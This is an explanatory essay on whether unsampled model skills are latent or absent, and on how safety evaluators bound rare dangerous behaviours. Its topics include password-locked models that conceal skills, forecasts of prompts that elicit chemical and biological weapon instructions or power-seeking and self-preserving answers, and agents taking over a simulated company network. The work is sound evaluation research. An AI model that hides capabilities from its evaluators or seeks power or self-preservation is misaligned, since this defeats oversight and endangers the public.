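Light training can reveal a skill without a password or a suitable scaffold. If training on a few solved problems made the password model solve thousands of unrelated ones, the examples could hardly have contained the whole skill, so the training must have used something already in the parameters. If such training failed to unlock the skill, the skill would wrongly count as absent under the light-training criterion, even though the password would still reveal it.

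The light-training criterion is less convincing when the missing skill is easy to teach. Someone who knows only the rules of chess may learn in one lesson how to force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, and then do it from positions the lesson never covered. By this criterion, the beginner had the ability before the lesson, but most people would say that the beginner was only able to learn it. Adding a control who doesn't know the rules doesn't settle the question. That person would learn nothing from the same lesson, which shows that knowing the rules was necessary but not that the beginner already had the ability.

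Many composition experiments resemble the chess lesson. Qu's 100 worked chains helped only the models that already knew both operations, so that knowledge was necessary, but it doesn't follow that the models already had the rule for chaining the operations.

Success after a small amount of training is good evidence of a latent capability only when the training examples contain too little information to teach that capability. If five solutions restore a broad mathematical skill, the model must have had nearly all of the skill before. But if 100 chains teach a model to apply the second operation to the result of the first, it could have learned nearly all of the new behaviour from those examples.

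### The case for "absent"

The best argument for calling an unsampled composition absent is that people ask what a model can do because they want to know what they can get from it. They can't get a solution that doesn't appear in any feasible number of samples. Counting it as a capability because its probability is above zero would credit UNIFORM with every theorem in mathematics. Reinforcement learning that makes the solution common gives people something they couldn't get before, so it is natural to call that a new capability.

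Wang and colleagues also require a feasible problem to meet a threshold of 0.125, which they set to exclude lucky guesses. For the novice, this works better than a budget alone, because a hit rate of 0.005 stays below the threshold however many throws the novice makes.

The password model is the best counterexample to their definition. It can fail on any number of samples from ordinary prompts, yet it has a skill that its builders can demonstrate at any time. A defender could reasonably reply that exhaustive sampling should cover other prompts too, but that replaces the budget criterion with the elicitation criterion and requires a rule about which prompts are allowed.

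Wang and colleagues write that zero successes in 128 samples end up "masking the model's underlying potential". In their own example, however, the zero doesn't mask any potential, because the individual steps are unreliable. Their verdict that the capability is absent is defensible for that chain if the standard is reliable success, but it doesn't show that every composition that sampling misses is absent in the same way.

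### The case for "latent"

Defenders of latency can argue that the model already has the component skills and that a small intervention makes them work together. Their evidence goes beyond the bare possibility of success. Cheng and colleagues' model with separate skills improved significantly after training on only 50 mixed questions, and Zhang and colleagues used a program to raise a strong model's scores without changing its parameters. If each composition were a separate new skill, one short intervention should not help with so many at once. It seems more natural to say that the model already had the ability but lacked the habit of using it or an opportunity to do so.

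The best reply is that a person or model can have every component skill and still lack the ability to combine them. The chess player can make each move in the winning sequence, and anyone who can write the alphabet can write each letter of any sonnet, but neither the winning sequence nor the sonnet is latent in any useful sense. Choosing each step and carrying its result into the next are additional skills.

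This reply is strongest for tasks that require a search, such as proofs and chess, where a chain contains many choices that general advice doesn't settle. It is weaker when the prompt states the order of the steps and the model reliably performs each one. Training may then only need to add a single rule that applies to every chain. Whether the model already had that rule depends on its earlier training, since pretraining on code may have taught it and later fine-tuning on single functions may have hidden it.

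### Stating the budget and the starting point

Qu's view that the answer depends on the model's state before training also allows for degrees. A solution that appears once in five samples and one that appears once in 100,000 can both be cases of amplification, but they present very different problems for training. The boundaries between regimes also depend on the algorithm, the checker and the number of outputs sampled during training.

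"The base model" has to refer to a particular version, because a model's starting state affects what it gains from training. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining. This improved success both on a single attempt and over many attempts, whereas the usual method of training on worked solutions before reinforcement learning mainly concentrated the model's output on fewer solutions. Qu also cites Gandhi and colleagues, who found that models gained less from the same training if they initially lacked behaviors such as checking and backtracking. Two models with similar scores can therefore improve by different amounts when trained the same way.

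Qu measures the rate of complete solutions and the success rate on the least reliable step. The second measurement also separates the two models that each succeed once in 410 attempts, because the least reliable step succeeds 30% of the time in one and practically always in the other. Qu recommends classifying a model before seeing the results of training, so that no one calls a composition latent only because training happened to produce it.

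One could object that this approach makes a model's capabilities depend on the price of computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, more solutions fall within a feasible budget, so a capability that was absent in January could be latent in June even though the model hasn't changed. This seems wrong if a capability is a property of the model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes narrow from wide abilities, which answers much of this objection. Narrow abilities depend only on a person's internal makeup, so exact duplicates share them, while wide abilities also depend on the surroundings. Success within an affordable budget is a wide ability, like a thief's ability to open a lock before the owner comes home, which can change even if the thief and the lock don't. The success probability under fixed prompts and settings is closer to a narrow ability, because cheaper computing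 doesn't affect it. But it varies continuously, and there is no particular value at which a latent capability becomes absent.

A precise report can often avoid the words "latent" and "absent". For the string model, it could give the success rates on whole chains when the model worked alone, when the program helped, and after the model had imitated the assembled solutions. Anyone who accepts these results and still asks whether the ability was "really" there has to say which of the five criteria they mean.

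## What very rare behaviour means for safety evaluation

Safety evaluators often test a model for a dangerous behaviour a few hundred or a few thousand times without seeing it. If they call the behaviour absent because it didn't appear in as many samples as they could practically run, their conclusion covers only the prompts and number of attempts they tried. It may no longer hold once a billion people use the model, when someone searches for the behaviour on purpose, or after a little further training. Calling the behaviour latent because its probability is above zero doesn't help either, since the same is true of almost any text.

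### From a thousand tests to a billion uses

Suppose a model does something harmful with probability 10⁻⁷ each time someone uses it. A thousand tests have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing the behaviour even once, but a billion uses will produce it about 100 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models answer billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands.

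By the rule of three, these are the highest rates that a run of harmless tests leaves plausible:

| Tests without a single case | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Cases in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000003% | 3 |

People who want the behaviour can also select for it themselves. A probability of 10⁻⁷ corresponds to about 23 bits of selection. Someone who finds a prompt that raises the probability to one in a thousand has supplied about 13 of those bits, and a thousand attempts with that prompt will probably supply the rest. The attempts only help a person who can recognise a success. But an accident, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, does damage whether or not anyone was looking for that behaviour.

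Behaviours with the same average rate can pose different risks. Every prompt might have a 10⁻⁷ chance of producing the behaviour, or one prompt in ten million might produce it every time. Either way, a billion uses with different prompts yield about 100 cases. But in the second situation, anyone who finds one of the sensitive prompts can repeat the behaviour at will. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the probability separately for each prompt and call it the prompt's elicitation probability.

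### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Their method uses a small set of prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. For large n, they assume that

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

and fit the constants C and c to the ten riskiest prompts in the small set. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in random samples. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the formula predicts that it will halve again with each further factor of ten. One prompt in 10,000 should reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 should reach 10⁻¹.

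For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. They then used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

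Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same information, so they are better evidence for the extrapolation than for the size of the danger. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a key word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the highest probability would exceed one half.

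The researchers also tested whether instructions that assign a model a role, such as health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 on the questions where an evaluator needs a forecast, which are those where no instruction in the small set had raised the probability above one half.

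The large sets were at most a thousand times the size of the small ones and came from the same source. Real attackers adapt their prompts to the model, which Jones and colleagues did not test. The method would probably also fail on a password-locked model, because its behaviour on ordinary prompts doesn't indicate how it behaves with the password. The formula also cannot show that a behaviour is absent. For any positive c, Q(n) approaches 1 as n grows, so a long enough extrapolation always predicts a prompt that produces the behaviour nearly every time.

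### Milestones and expert help

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate the success rate on tasks with many steps when it is too small to observe. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) describe and test both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

The milestone method divides a task into stages. The evaluator starts the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it passes, and multiplies the pass rates. If an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, its estimated success rate on the whole task is one in 10,000. The evaluator would need 10,000 attempts on average to see one complete success, but only about 40 to see one success at every milestone.

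In the second method, expert best-of-N, the model proposes several continuations at each step, and the evaluator ranks them by their probability under the model. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the one in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the first position costs 1 bit, the second 2.6 and the tenth 6.8. The estimated success probability after k steps is

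1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(i_k(i_k + 1))

Højmark and colleagues tested the methods on tasks that agents solved often enough to measure directly. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and each step of a task depended on the one before. They ran each task 100 times from the start and 100 times from each milestone. When a complete run counted only if every intermediate answer was right and in order, the milestone estimates were accurate, and the measured success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on only one task in ten. When only the final answer counted, as it usually does in practice, the estimates were consistently too low, and the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks. They explain that the method considers only one sequence of milestones, although an agent may reach the answer another way.

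Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates correlated little with the true rates. The formula at least halves the estimate at each step, even when the expert accepts the model's first choice. A model that needed no help over 20 steps would get an estimated success rate of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

The milestone method could also overestimate an agent's success, though underestimates are more dangerous in a safety test. A prepared starting point may be tidier than the state an agent's own earlier work would leave. Yuan and colleagues' string model was good at single functions but poor at pairs, which shows how far results on separate steps can overstate success on the whole task. The product of milestone rates is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound on the true success rate.

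### What a failed attempt erases

A milestone test can also end with no successes at any stage. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what that result implies about an agent that gets many attempts. Their answer depends on whether the agent has to start over after a failure or keeps its earlier progress, as it might if files from completed stages stay on the disk.

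Suppose a task has four milestones, each attempt at a milestone succeeds with probability 0.01, and the agent can make 100 attempts in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row and has about a one in a million chance of finishing. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes among the 100 attempts and has a 1.8% chance. Saved progress has the same effect as a checker that recognises each correct stage.

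Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a 2024 result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Ten failures at a single milestone are compatible with a success rate of up to 31% at the 97.5% confidence level. The forty failures together are more informative, because they would almost never occur if the success rate were 31% at every milestone. If all four milestones share the same rate, the upper limit falls to 8.8%.

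From these forty failures, the researchers calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

Both figures assume that an agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't verify this assumption, which fails if successes share a cause. For example, if an agent passes every milestone in a careful mode that it enters in 1% of its runs, and passes none otherwise, it completes two milestones in one run out of 100. Multiplying the two pass rates would give one in 10,000.

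### A test range with 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a longer chain. Its test range, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network that an agent must complete 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 runs.

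If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a completion rate of 30% would imply a success rate of 0.3^(1/32), or 96.3%, per step, and a completion rate of 60% would imply 98.4%. Reducing the error rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore be enough to double the completion rate. But with only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and about 26% to 88% for 6, so some of the apparent improvement could be luck.

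The average number of completed steps can be used to test the assumption that steps are independent and equally likely to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability s and a run stops at its first failure, the average is s + s² + … + s³². Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which would imply an s of about 0.953 and complete success in about 22% of runs, but it completed none of its ten runs.

The same comparison is possible for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026), the American counterpart of AISI, reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a joint evaluation, and TechInformed reports that it finished one run in ten.

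| Model | Average steps | Complete runs predicted from the average | Complete runs observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

A model with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, so the Opus result alone is weak evidence. But all three models finished fewer runs than the averages predict, with four in total instead of about nine. If the averages are exact, a total that low would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

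The natural explanation is that some steps are much harder than others. A model that always completed the first 16 steps and always failed the seventeenth would also average 16 and never finish. Mythos Preview's unfinished runs fit this explanation, because they averaged about 18 steps. If all steps were equally hard and 30% of runs finished, the unfinished runs would average about 12. On a second range, designed to test attacks on industrial control systems, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes first. AISI warned that this failure did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. The newer version finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts.

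Bottlenecks make progress harder to predict. The rise from 30% to 60% could come from small improvements at all 32 steps, or from doubling the success rate at one hard step when the rest were already reliable. If one step is the bottleneck, a model could go from almost never finishing to finishing most runs by improving at that step alone, and its average performance on the other 31 would give little warning. An evaluator would learn more from the success rate at each step, among the runs that reach it, than from the average number of steps completed.

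Running out of tokens can also look like a bottleneck. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and the April version of Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million might therefore never have seen a model complete the range, however many runs they did.

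### What to claim after zero successes

The limit of 0.3% after 1,000 failures holds only for the tested version of the model, with the same kinds of prompts, tools and sampling settings, and the same token limit and checker. It doesn't show that the model can't do the task. After ten failures in ten attempts, as on AISI's range, the limit is 26%, so a model that finishes one run in four could still fail all ten.

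The report should state the token limit because it can change the result as much as the number of attempts does. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than published evaluations usually allow. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a much larger increase added almost nothing. Because no single limit suits every test, they recommend reporting performance over a wide range of limits. If scores are still rising at the highest limit, AISI treats the score there as a lower bound on what the model can do.

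Evaluators should also report any feedback the model gets, because feedback adds selection. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers after their first on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. This added 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9 when they did not. An attacker who can test every attempt is closer to the condition with feedback.

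Evaluators with a fixed token budget have to trade the number of attempts against their length. Ten runs of 100 million tokens use as many tokens as 1,000 runs of 1 million. The short runs give a tighter limit on the success rate, but only for an agent that stops at 1 million tokens. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. An evaluator could first use a few long runs to find such a budget, then use the remaining tokens for repeated runs at that length.

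Results on separate steps can also help show whether a model that never completes a task in testing might do so after a small change. In Qu's experiment, the Qwen models that knew both operations and those that knew only one all scored zero on complete solutions at first. Training on 100 worked examples made some chains solvable for the models that knew both operations, but did not do so for the models that knew only one. If outsiders can fine-tune a model, its evaluators should therefore test the separate steps and try some light training themselves before they rely on a score of zero for the complete task.
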